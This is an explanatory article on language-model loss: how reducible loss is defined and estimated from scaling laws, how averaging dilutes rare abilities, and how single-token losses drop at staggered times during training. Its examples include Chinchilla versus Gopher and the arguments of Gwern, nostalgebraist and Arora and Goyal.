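# Whether small differences in language-model loss hide large differences in capability

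## What reducible loss is and how little of it is left

A language model takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible continuation. Developers first pretrain a large model to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus. They then post-train it, using further examples and reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Pretraining minimises the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts on average. For large models, most of the loss can't be removed, because much of what people write next is unpredictable. The part that can still be removed, called the reducible loss, is less than one unit on the scale researchers use. Two models can therefore have nearly equal losses, and researchers disagree about whether their capabilities are also nearly equal.

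### From a sentence to a loss

A token is the unit of text that a model predicts, usually a word or a piece of one. For example, a model might read "Salt dissolves in water" as four tokens and, based on the words before each one, give them probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8. The error on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the four errors are 4.61, 3.00, 0.69 and 0.22. Their average, 2.13, is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 8.4, which means the model did as well on average as if it had guessed evenly among 8.4 options for each token.

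The average loss per token depends on how the text is split. If another tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) split "dissolves" in two, the same total of 8.52 nats would be divided by five tokens and the loss would drop to 1.70, even though the predictions were no better. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, where a plain English letter takes one byte. The example is 23 bytes long and its total loss is 12.3 bits (8.52 nats), so its loss is 0.53 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

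### The part that training can remove

Suppose a text reads "the coin came up" and the coin is fair. The best possible model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is 0.69 nats. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.22 half the time and 1.61 the other half, which averages 0.92. Of that, 0.69 nats are unavoidable because the coin is random, and the other 0.22 are reducible loss (the figures are rounded).

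The same split holds in general. Write p(y) for the true probability that token y comes next in some context, and q(y) for the model's probability. Then

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The left side is the expected loss in that context. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, which does not depend on q, so training cannot lower it. The second sum is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the true probability to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaged over all contexts, loss equals entropy plus KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this as an exact identity for any model, with the entropy term as the loss of an ideal predictor. That term is the irreducible loss, or floor. The rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss, which *Effective Frontiers*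 (2026) defines as total loss minus the entropy of the data.

The floor depends on the text and on how much context the predictor sees, so losses measured on different texts are not comparable. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the loss of Qwen2.5-72B on two samples of web pages. It was 0.479 nats per byte on pages from 2019 and 0.395 on pages from August 2026.

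They also give reducible loss a more concrete interpretation. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives 70% probability come next 70% of the time. For a calibrated model, reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model's prediction leaves out. A model that ignores context and always predicts the overall frequency of each word is perfectly calibrated but leaves out nearly all of this information. Real pretrained models are close to calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections that used only a model's own output probabilities, the loss of 45 public models fell by less than 0.34%. A better correction might reduce the loss further, so the test does not put an upper limit on calibration error, but it suggests that reducible loss comes mostly from clues in the context that the model fails to use. Reducible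 loss does not distinguish between missed clues about the next step of a proof and missed clues about somebody's middle name.

### The scaling law, and two models from 2022

Nobody can look up the entropy of natural text, so researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted the formula

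L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal process that generates the data. A/N^α is the shortfall of a model that has only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the shortfall from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The printed constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28; Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, quote them beside more precise values that they found in the source files of the paper. With these exponents, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term. Neither touches E.

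Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which had used the same amount of computation. Putting these sizes into the formula gives:

- Chinchilla: 0.083 from size and 0.163 from data, so 0.25 nats above the floor and a loss of 1.94;
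- Gopher: 0.052 from size and 0.251 from data, so 0.30 nats above the floor and a loss of 1.99.

Chinchilla's loss is 0.057 nats lower than Gopher's. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual next token is 14.4% for Chinchilla and 13.6% for Gopher.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects where guessing earns 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This comparison makes people suspect that small differences in loss hide large differences in ability. But whether the 0.057-nat difference in loss is small depends on what it is compared with. It is under 3% of Gopher's total loss but 19% of its reducible loss. Chinchilla's error rate on MMLU was also 19% lower than Gopher's, at 32.4% against 40.0%. One pair of models can't establish that reducible loss and error rate fall in proportion, and the two percentages would no longer match under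 a different estimate of the irreducible loss. Still, a 7.6-point gain is less surprising when the difference in loss is described as a fifth of the reducible loss rather than as 0.06 nats.

The gain was also uneven. Chinchilla's advantage was 10.7 points on RACE-h, a reading test for high-school pupils, and 7 points on Natural Questions, where the model had to recall facts with five worked examples and no documents. It was 1.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and zero on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, among them college mathematics and formal logic. Scores on single subjects are noisy, so these results only weakly support the view that the extra training improved factual recall more than reasoning. But the results across all these tests show that the same difference in average loss can accompany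 anything from no change in a score to a large one.

Chinchilla and Gopher are not an exact comparison. Chinchilla used a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of sources. Its tokenizer shares 94.15% of its vocabulary with Gopher's, so a nat per token is not quite the same unit for both. The two losses above are also predictions from a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters, and both models are far larger than that. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's measured perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. The difference is 0.08 nats per unit of text, though perplexity on this benchmark is conventionally calculated per word, and words are longer than tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution with this result because Chinchilla trained on four times as much data and may have seen more of the test text.

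### How well anyone knows the floor

The formula's floor is a fitted constant, and a later fit has already changed it. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, accurate to about 0.01 in loss. They fitted the same formula to these points and got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because its code averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which the original team has confirmed. The exponent β was also rounded from 0.2849 in the source files to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

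The table works out both models under each set of constants, in nats per token.

| Constants | Floor | Chinchilla above floor | Gopher above floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.057 |
| Unrounded | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.046 |
| Refit of 2024 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.026 |

The refit deserves more trust because it implies that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is how the team trained Chinchilla and what their two other estimation methods recommend. The original constants imply about 70. The refit raises the floor by 0.13 nats, more than twice the largest gap in the table, and cuts Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss by over a third.

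When two models are scored on the same text, the floor E cancels out of the difference between their losses, so revising the estimate of E doesn't change that difference. The gaps in the last column of the table change only because they are calculated from the formula, whose other constants changed together with E. The difference in loss between two models can therefore be measured directly, but any estimate of how much loss is left to remove depends on an extrapolation.

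The same uncertainty applies to recent open models, whose losses are closer to the floor than those of Chinchilla and Gopher. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored several base models (models before post-training) on 96 passages from web pages of August 2026, a date chosen to reduce overlap with training data. They estimated the floor for this text at 0.317 nats per byte by extrapolating from model families whose largest members have about 15 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table are in nats per token, converted at 4.8 bytes per token, the average for the Qwen tokenizer on these passages.

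| Base model | Loss, nats per byte | Above the fitted floor, nats per token | Range, if the floor moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.37 | 0.29–0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.366 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.51 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.353 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.340 | 0.11 | 0.03–0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.334 | 0.08 | 0–0.35 |

The zero in the bottom row is there because the authors capped the estimated floor at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own loss. Floors from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte fitted the data acceptably, but that model had already reached 0.334, and the true floor cannot be higher than a loss some model has achieved. The best model in the table therefore has somewhere between zero and a third of a nat per token left to gain on this text. The lower limit on the floor rests only on extrapolation.

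Measuring the entropy of language directly would show how much reducible loss is left. But *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that estimates of this entropy converge extremely slowly, so it remains unclear whether the trends they show are lasting or an effect of limited samples.

The differences between models in the table are more reliable. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by 0.0065 nats per byte, or 0.03 nats per token, which is about the size of the refitted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. But which of two such models has the lower loss can depend on the text and on the context they receive. In a separate comparison for models trained on educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of context, Kimi-K2 had the lower loss, at 0.638 bits per byte against 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study measured losses but not benchmark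 scores, so it updates the estimate of the fraction of reducible loss that remains but doesn't show how much that fraction matters for capability.

### What the remaining fraction might contain

*Effective Frontiers* treats reducible loss as a sum over patterns in the data, each weighted by how often it occurs. A few patterns are very common, and the rest form a long tail of rare ones. Models learn the common patterns first, so the ones a large model still lacks are in the tail. The account is theoretical, and a pattern in it could be a rule of inference or the population of a village. Which kind makes up most of the tail determines whether two models whose losses differ by a few hundredths of a nat can differ greatly in reasoning, knowledge and the ability to keep a long text coherent.

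People disagree about how the remaining reducible loss relates to capability. Some think it reflects the most valuable abilities, because the tokens that depend on those abilities are too rare to affect the average much. Others think it is mostly obscure facts, plus noise that looks reducible only because the fitted floor is too low, so lowering the loss further would bring little noticeable improvement. A third view is that loss determines ability once the training data are fixed, so two models trained on the same text to the same loss will score about the same on tests, whatever their size.

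## How averaging shrinks a rare but important ability

Suppose two models predict a text equally well except on a share f of its tokens. On those tokens one model has an ability that the other lacks, and the ability saves it g nats each time. Averaged over the whole text, its loss is lower by

ΔL = f · g

If an ability lowers the loss by an average of g nats on a fraction f of tokens, it lowers the average loss by ΔL = fg. When f is small enough, ΔL is tiny, however much the ability matters. g depends only on the probabilities the model gives the right tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 1 lowers its loss by 0.69 nats, and raising it from 0.01 to 1 lowers it by 4.61. The dose in a prescription and an adjective in a restaurant review add the same amount to the total loss if the model gives the right word the same probability in both.

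By the same formula, Chinchilla's estimated average advantage of 0.057 nats over Gopher could come from a loss that is 0.057 nats lower on every token, 0.69 nats lower on 8% of tokens, or 4.61 nats lower on 1.2% of them.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives a well-known example using the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect names with pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss on the pronoun is 1 bit. A model that is certain of "she" has zero loss there. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is only 0.014 bits per character, which Gwern rounds to "under 0.02", even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

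Averaged over the sentence's roughly 14 tokens, the same advantage is about 0.05 nats per token, nearly the whole gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. If such a pronoun came up once in 500 tokens of ordinary text, the advantage would shrink to 0.0014 nats per token. Gwern estimates that longer-range errors, such as calling a character "alive" and then "dead" ten sentences later, account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He offers his figures as illustrations, based on watching small character-level models train.

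### How much text it takes to notice the difference

If an ability lowers the loss by 0.69 nats on only one token in 10,000, it lowers the mean loss by about 0.00007 nats per token. Any measurement of that difference on a finite text includes chance error, whose typical size is the standard error. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers need enough text to bring the standard error down to about a third of it.

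If each model reads its own sample of n tokens, and losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference in average loss is σ√(2/n). For a difference of ΔL to equal three standard errors, each sample must contain n = 18σ²/ΔL² tokens. Scoring both models on the same text needs far fewer tokens, because a token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting the losses removes this shared difficulty. If the difference between the two losses on a token has a standard deviation of τ, the number needed is n = 9τ²/ΔL². The values of σ and τ in the first two rows of the table are assumptions, chosen to show the orders of magnitude.

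| Comparison | Standard deviation, nats | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts | σ = 2 | 15 billion per model |
| Same text, small differences on every token | τ = 0.3 | 170 million |
| Same text, identical predictions wherever the ability is irrelevant | τ = 0.007 | 90,000 |
| Separate samples of only the relevant tokens | σ = 2 | 150 per model |

In the first two rows, an ability ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much text to detect. The amounts would be larger for real text, because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. Even a reliable measurement would not show what caused the difference, since a slightly better estimate of comma frequency could lower the mean loss by the same amount. Researchers use tests of specific abilities because, as the last row shows, a test made up only of relevant cases has no other tokens to dilute the result.

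Collobert and colleagues ran into this problem in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). They asked whether a model could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separated people from simple n-gram models, which predict from counts of short sequences. The 0.2 appears to be the difference between 1.46 bits for the best n-gram model they cited and 1.25 bits for people who gambled on the next character in an experiment. An older guessing experiment had put people at 0.6 to 1.3 bits, so the gap might have been anywhere from 0.16 to 0.86 bits.

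They thought that measuring the loss precisely enough might take a prohibitive amount of data. They also thought that the most frequent phrases largely determined its value, whereas a model of syntax should treat rare but legal phrases as equally important. So they gave up cross-entropy and trained a network to score a real 11-word window above the same window with its middle word replaced. Starting from the word representations this network learned raised another network's score at recognising names in text from 81.5 to 88.7.

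Later language models went back to cross-entropy and still learned syntax. A model can learn an ability that changes the mean loss too little to measure, because training corrects errors token by token. Each time a model gives "she" a probability of 0.5 where it should have been certain, the correction is proportional to the missing 0.5, however little that token affects the mean. Rare abilities do take longer to learn, because the corrections are infrequent and compete with those from all the other tokens.

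### Gwern's case that the last bits are the deepest

Gwern quotes the question about the 0.2 bits, but not the pessimistic answer, and draws the opposite conclusion. Human writing depends on logic, causality and knowledge of other minds, so a perfect predictor would need all of these. A model first learns whatever reduces its loss fastest. Guessing evenly among all bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per character. In his rough account, learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether ice cream put in a freezer will melt. He estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits, and he thinks the remaining gap contains everything the model still fails to understand.

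He compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone performs everyday actions equally well, but people differ in the rare choices, where one mistake among millions of actions can put somebody in prison. A small average improvement could matter a great deal if it came from making those choices better.

The dilution formula proves that lacking a valuable ability can add little to a model's average loss. Arithmetic can't prove the argument's other claim, that the remaining loss comes from missing valuable abilities. Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss of 0.25 nats could come from about 3,600 missing abilities worth 0.00007 nats each, but it could equally come from 3,600 obscure facts that come up just as often. Telling these apart requires evidence about what models actually get wrong.

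Gwern writes that the argument never convinced him by itself, because it felt like a magic trick. He thought logical reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The architecture might be unable to learn abstraction at any size. Or a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning anything deeper, in which case the second claim would be false. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, changed his mind. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which its predecessor GPT-2 mostly could not.

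He concludes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures are almost certainly in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because he got it by taking the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. The 1.73 comes from a fitted scaling formula, and such formulas normally use nats. If it were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats, far below even the lower published estimate of the loss floor, 1.69 nats, although that estimate is for a different text and tokenizer. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is 25%. The two figures may also refer to different test texts.

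Gwern asked what another fall in loss, from 1.73 to about 1.24, would bring if computation grew a thousandfold. By his figures, that step is less than a third of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. With the units corrected, it is 0.49 nats against 0.57, nearly as large, so his forecast should have been bolder. But his formula has no floor term and predicts that the loss will keep falling towards zero, which cannot happen. The drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 supports the view that a large fall in loss brings new abilities, but it is weak evidence about differences of hundredths of a nat because it is ten times the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher.

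### The reply that the slice may be too thin to reach

The blogger nostalgebraist took the opposite side the following year. His post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) divides the argument for scaling into four steps:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that got there would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
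4. The abilities arrive fast enough, at a scale people can afford, to matter.

He accepts the first three and questions the fourth. He suggests that most of the abilities people care about may lie in "the very last tiny sliver of loss" above the floor. Under the 2022 scaling law's printed exponents, getting closer to the floor by cutting the data term to a thousandth of its present size would take about 50 billion times as much data. The progress would also be hard to detect, because so small a difference in loss couldn't be distinguished from sampling noise without a vastly larger test set.

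He also doubted that GPT-3's results showed the fourth step was true. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt scored about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Prompting partly measures whether a model can guess which task the user means, so GPT-3 may have had abilities that the tests missed. Otherwise, the extra size had added little.

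The thin-slice scenario requires models to learn the important abilities last, and the dilution formula does not imply that they do. A model can learn an ability early even if that ability contributes almost nothing to the mean loss. nostalgebraist's own account of training gives a reason to expect this. Raising the right token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces loss as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at what it does worst, and the model becomes passable at many things before it is good at any.

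Nostalgebraist tested this on a list of American presidents. OpenAI had presented a question-and-answer test in which only models of around 3 billion parameters seemed to have learned their order. He gave smaller GPT-2 models the list itself, and they often ranked the right next name in the top ten even when they did not rank it first. The models had partly learned the order well before their top answers showed it. He took such results as a reason for modest expectations of larger models, which on this view mostly make existing abilities more reliable.

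By November 2021 he no longer fully endorsed the post. He added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks. Its organisers had shown two examples of smooth improvement and two of sudden jumps at around 100 billion parameters.

Later developments have undermined his forecast more than his reasoning. He expected models to remain weak at abstract reasoning and achieve little with it, but they have since become very good at mathematics and programming. Developers also post-trained those models with reinforcement learning, however, so lower pretraining loss does not account for all of the improvement. Chinchilla and Gopher offer a cleaner comparison because their scores come from pretrained models. Chinchilla's higher MMLU score came with a small, achievable reduction in loss, so not all useful abilities depend on the last small reduction in loss.

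A weaker worry remains that some abilities may account for too little of the loss for training to reach them. Nobody knows how much loss is left to remove, because estimates of the lowest achievable loss are so uncertain.

### A theory that turns lost nats into skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive ability from loss mathematically. They begin with the puzzle of why a tenfold increase in data, which barely changes the loss, changes a model's behaviour so much. Their answer is that most of the loss is the entropy of language, and mistakes of understanding show up in the rest. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computation, this reducible part falls by a factor of 10^0.28, or roughly half. (They print the floor as 1.61 instead of 1.69, but the theory uses only the exponents.)

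A sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd illustrates the link between loss and ability. In it, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen. A model split evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of which is reducible.

The theory generalises this example. It treats text as a collection of passages and assumes that understanding each passage takes k skills, drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each passage. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that need that skill. A further assumption, called Cloze Sufficiency, is that the model's average loss on the questions equals its reducible loss on ordinary text, to within a factor of about 1.1.

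Lower loss then means fewer passages with errors, but the errors could still all fall on the same skills. Random assignment limits how far this can go. Each passage involves several randomly chosen skills, so a small set of passages cannot account for most of the uses of many different skills. If errors affect a share θ of passages, then at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, for any α and β that satisfy

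H(θ) < kθ [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). For example, with eight skills per passage and errors on 10% of passages, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 31% or less. If errors fall to 5% of passages, the limit for those skills drops to 17%. More skills per passage make the guarantee stronger. With 16 skills and errors on 10% of passages, the limit is 24% instead of 31%, which is why the theory predicts that complex text teaches more than simple text at the same loss.

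Suppose a model has reached some level of competence at single skills. The theory guarantees that a tenfold scale-up, which halves the model's reducible loss, will bring it to the same level on pairs of skills. A second tenfold scale-up extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 possible groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would have to handle most of them without having seen them together.

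The proof joins passages in pairs and counts a pair as failed if the model makes an error in either half. Halving the loss per passage brings the loss per pair down to the original loss per passage, so the original guarantee applies to pairs. But the joined passages keep only their original questions. The two skills in a pair can therefore come from different passages, and the model can answer both questions correctly without using the skills together. This is weaker than what people usually mean by combining skills, such as applying a rule of physics inside a legal argument.

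The conclusion depends even more on Cloze Sufficiency, the assumption that reducible loss measures failures of understanding. This is the second of the two claims in Gwern's argument. Arora and Goyal support it with a theorem. If a model's reducible loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-choice question about the next word that it gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). The model has to pick which of two long lists contains the next word, a kind of question Arora and Goyal call fairly artificial. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 14%. At 0.25, Chinchilla's estimated average, it is 71%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing. The theorem shows that very low reducible loss at one point implies few errors on that kind of question, but not that the remaining loss comes from failures of reasoning rather than from missing facts.

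The guarantee also leaves out the rare abilities that affect average loss least. When skills differ in frequency, the theorem weights each one by how often text requires it, and frequent skills tend to improve first. In the example with eight skills, the guarantee covers 80% of skills by weight. An ability needed in one passage in 10,000 has a weight of at most 0.0001, so a model could lack it and still satisfy the theorem. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that many skills may never be learnt and that their theory cannot predict how fast a model improves within a specialised field such as mathematics.

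## How the loss is spread over individual tokens

Some tokens are much harder to predict than others. A large model is almost certain of "America" after "the United States of", but when a text introduces an unfamiliar person, it might give the right surname a probability of one in a thousand. Hard tokens account for most of the total loss, even though easy tokens outnumber them.

An invented text of 100 tokens shows the difference.

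| Number of tokens | Probability of the right token | Loss on each, nats | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 33.8% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 5.30 | 64.5% |

The mean loss is 0.82 nats. If the model gave each of the 70 easy tokens a probability of 1, the mean would fall by 0.014. If it doubled the probability of each of the ten hardest tokens, from 0.005 to 0.01, the mean would fall by 0.069, about five times as much.

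Real models show the same pattern. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million test tokens. Pythia is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of mixed text, and the models tested had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these tokens contributed little to the mean loss. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), where the model had given the right token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1024.

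Since loss can't go below zero, tokens whose loss is already near zero have little room to improve. If one good model has a lower loss than another, the difference must come mainly from the remaining tokens. But some of those tokens are unpredictable, and their loss can be a large share of the total even if a better model could reduce little of it.

### Whether single tokens improve suddenly

The mean loss falls smoothly as models grow. Michaud and colleagues proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of many sudden improvements. In their theory, a model's knowledge comes in pieces called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding numbers. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the k-th most frequently used quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α.

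Suppose each quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that use it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up those missing quanta gives

L(n) ≈ a + C · n^−α

where C is a constant. This is the dilution formula applied to everything the model has yet to learn. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size.

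"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" first tested its theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the model had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, but the drops came at different times, so the mean loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

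In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could be because most tokens depend on several quanta, but gradual learning would look much the same. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that what models learn may not come in discrete units. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between runs.

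"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta, the discrete skills in its theory, directly in the smallest Pythia model. It took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar loss gradients. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08 from Pythia's losses. The measurement's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is only weak support for the theory.

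### How staggered drops make a smooth curve

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They tracked the losses of individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code.

| What varied | Main runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
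| Training steps | 1 | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

The largest models were therefore trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The study covers a wide range of training, but its largest models were still far from the lowest loss they could have reached when training ended.

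Wang and colleagues considered three explanations for the smooth power law. It could come from the training process as a whole, from each token's loss following its own power law, or from different tokens improving at different times. They compared the same tokens across three runs with different random seeds. In the examples they show, a token's loss dropped at about the same point in each run and did not follow a power law, which favours the third explanation.

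They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the loss of each token:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here t is the training step, the amount of data or the model size. The curve starts at a plateau, falls by Δ and settles at ℓ_after. The learning time τ is the point where half the drop is complete. The sharpness λ sets the width of the drop, the middle 80% of which spans about 4.4/λ. For example, a token with Δ = 0.8 and ℓ_after = 0.2 starts with a loss of 1.0, passes 0.6 at its learning time and ends at 0.2. Δ can also be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises during training.

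The slope of such a curve is close to zero except around τ, where it forms a pulse. The rate at which the mean loss falls at any moment is the average of all the pulses. If every token had a pulse of the same shape g, that rate would depend only on the distribution of learning times, p(τ):

rate of fall at t ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

If the pulses are narrow, the loss therefore falls fastest when the most tokens are being learned. The measured learning times approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and a long tail learned late. Wang and colleagues combined this distribution with the average pulse and closely reproduced the rate at which the real loss fell, whether they varied training steps, data or model size.

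In the 2022 scaling law, doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term, so the tail thins out slowly. If the loss drops by the same amount on each test token the model learns, the model learns about 18% fewer test tokens with each doubling than with the one before.

When Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the average pulse had nearly the same shape in every group. The median drop in loss was about 0.8 nats, and it varied by at most 5% across seven kinds of data. So when the loss curve is flat late in training, few tokens are improving, but those that do improve by about as much as tokens did earlier.

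Some agreement between the reconstructed and real curves is expected, because the mean loss is the average of the token losses. If the sigmoids fit individual tokens well, their average should fit the mean. It is more informative that replacing all the individual pulses with a single average pulse had little effect. However, group averages can look alike even when the tokens within each group vary widely. Fitting a single sigmoid also assumes one main drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid to locate the main drop and don't claim that it describes learning exactly. The evidence that tokens improve at different times is therefore stronger than the evidence that each one improves in a single step.

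Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 19-million-parameter model with four combinations of training data and tokenizer. The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate at which the loss fell, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular setup.

They also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions, with equal numbers at each of ten lengths. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, and its mean loss fell in nearly a straight line over most of training, rather than following the power law seen in natural text. Because the researchers chose the mixture of easy and hard expressions, this is better evidence that the mixture shapes the loss curve than any observation of natural text could be.

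### Using learning times to speed up training

If learning times matter, a model should train faster when it sees more of the text it is ready to learn. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

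A second version predicted which samples would improve most and adjusted the mixture throughout training. It ran for 5 billion tokens and reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast. Both versions need estimates from an earlier training run, so they are worthwhile only if developers reuse those estimates.

The effects were much larger on the arithmetic task. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to expressions the model was about to learn let it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The benefit was greatest late in training. Individual drops in loss were no larger than before, but more of them happened early.

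These experiments show that learning times can be useful for choosing training data. On natural text, however, Wang and colleagues compared only losses, so the experiments don't show that the resulting models are more capable.

### What models learn late

Tokens with late learning times are the most likely to distinguish a model that has trained for longer, so it matters which tokens these are. Wang and colleagues compared average learning times in three ways.

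Models learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual text, then explicit reasoning, questions with answers, and finally code. They learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones, which may reflect how the tokenizer splits Chinese text or how much Chinese the training data contained.

Models also learned frequent tokens before rare ones. The trend ran across the whole range of frequencies, with small irregularities.

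The third comparison measured how much preceding text each token required. A closing bracket may need only the last few words, but the name of a character from an earlier page needs much more. The required length was the shortest context that gave the model 90% of the predictive performance it had with the full context. Tokens that needed a longer context came later, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens.

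These results fit Gwern's claim that difficult abilities come late, but they also fit the sceptics' expectation that obscure names and facts make up the remaining loss, since rare tokens include both. The three comparisons also overlap, since code has its own rare tokens and often refers back to distant lines. Wang and colleagues did not separate these effects, so code might come late because it requires reasoning, because its tokens are rare or because the training mixture contained less of it.

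### Breakthroughs inside a flat loss curve

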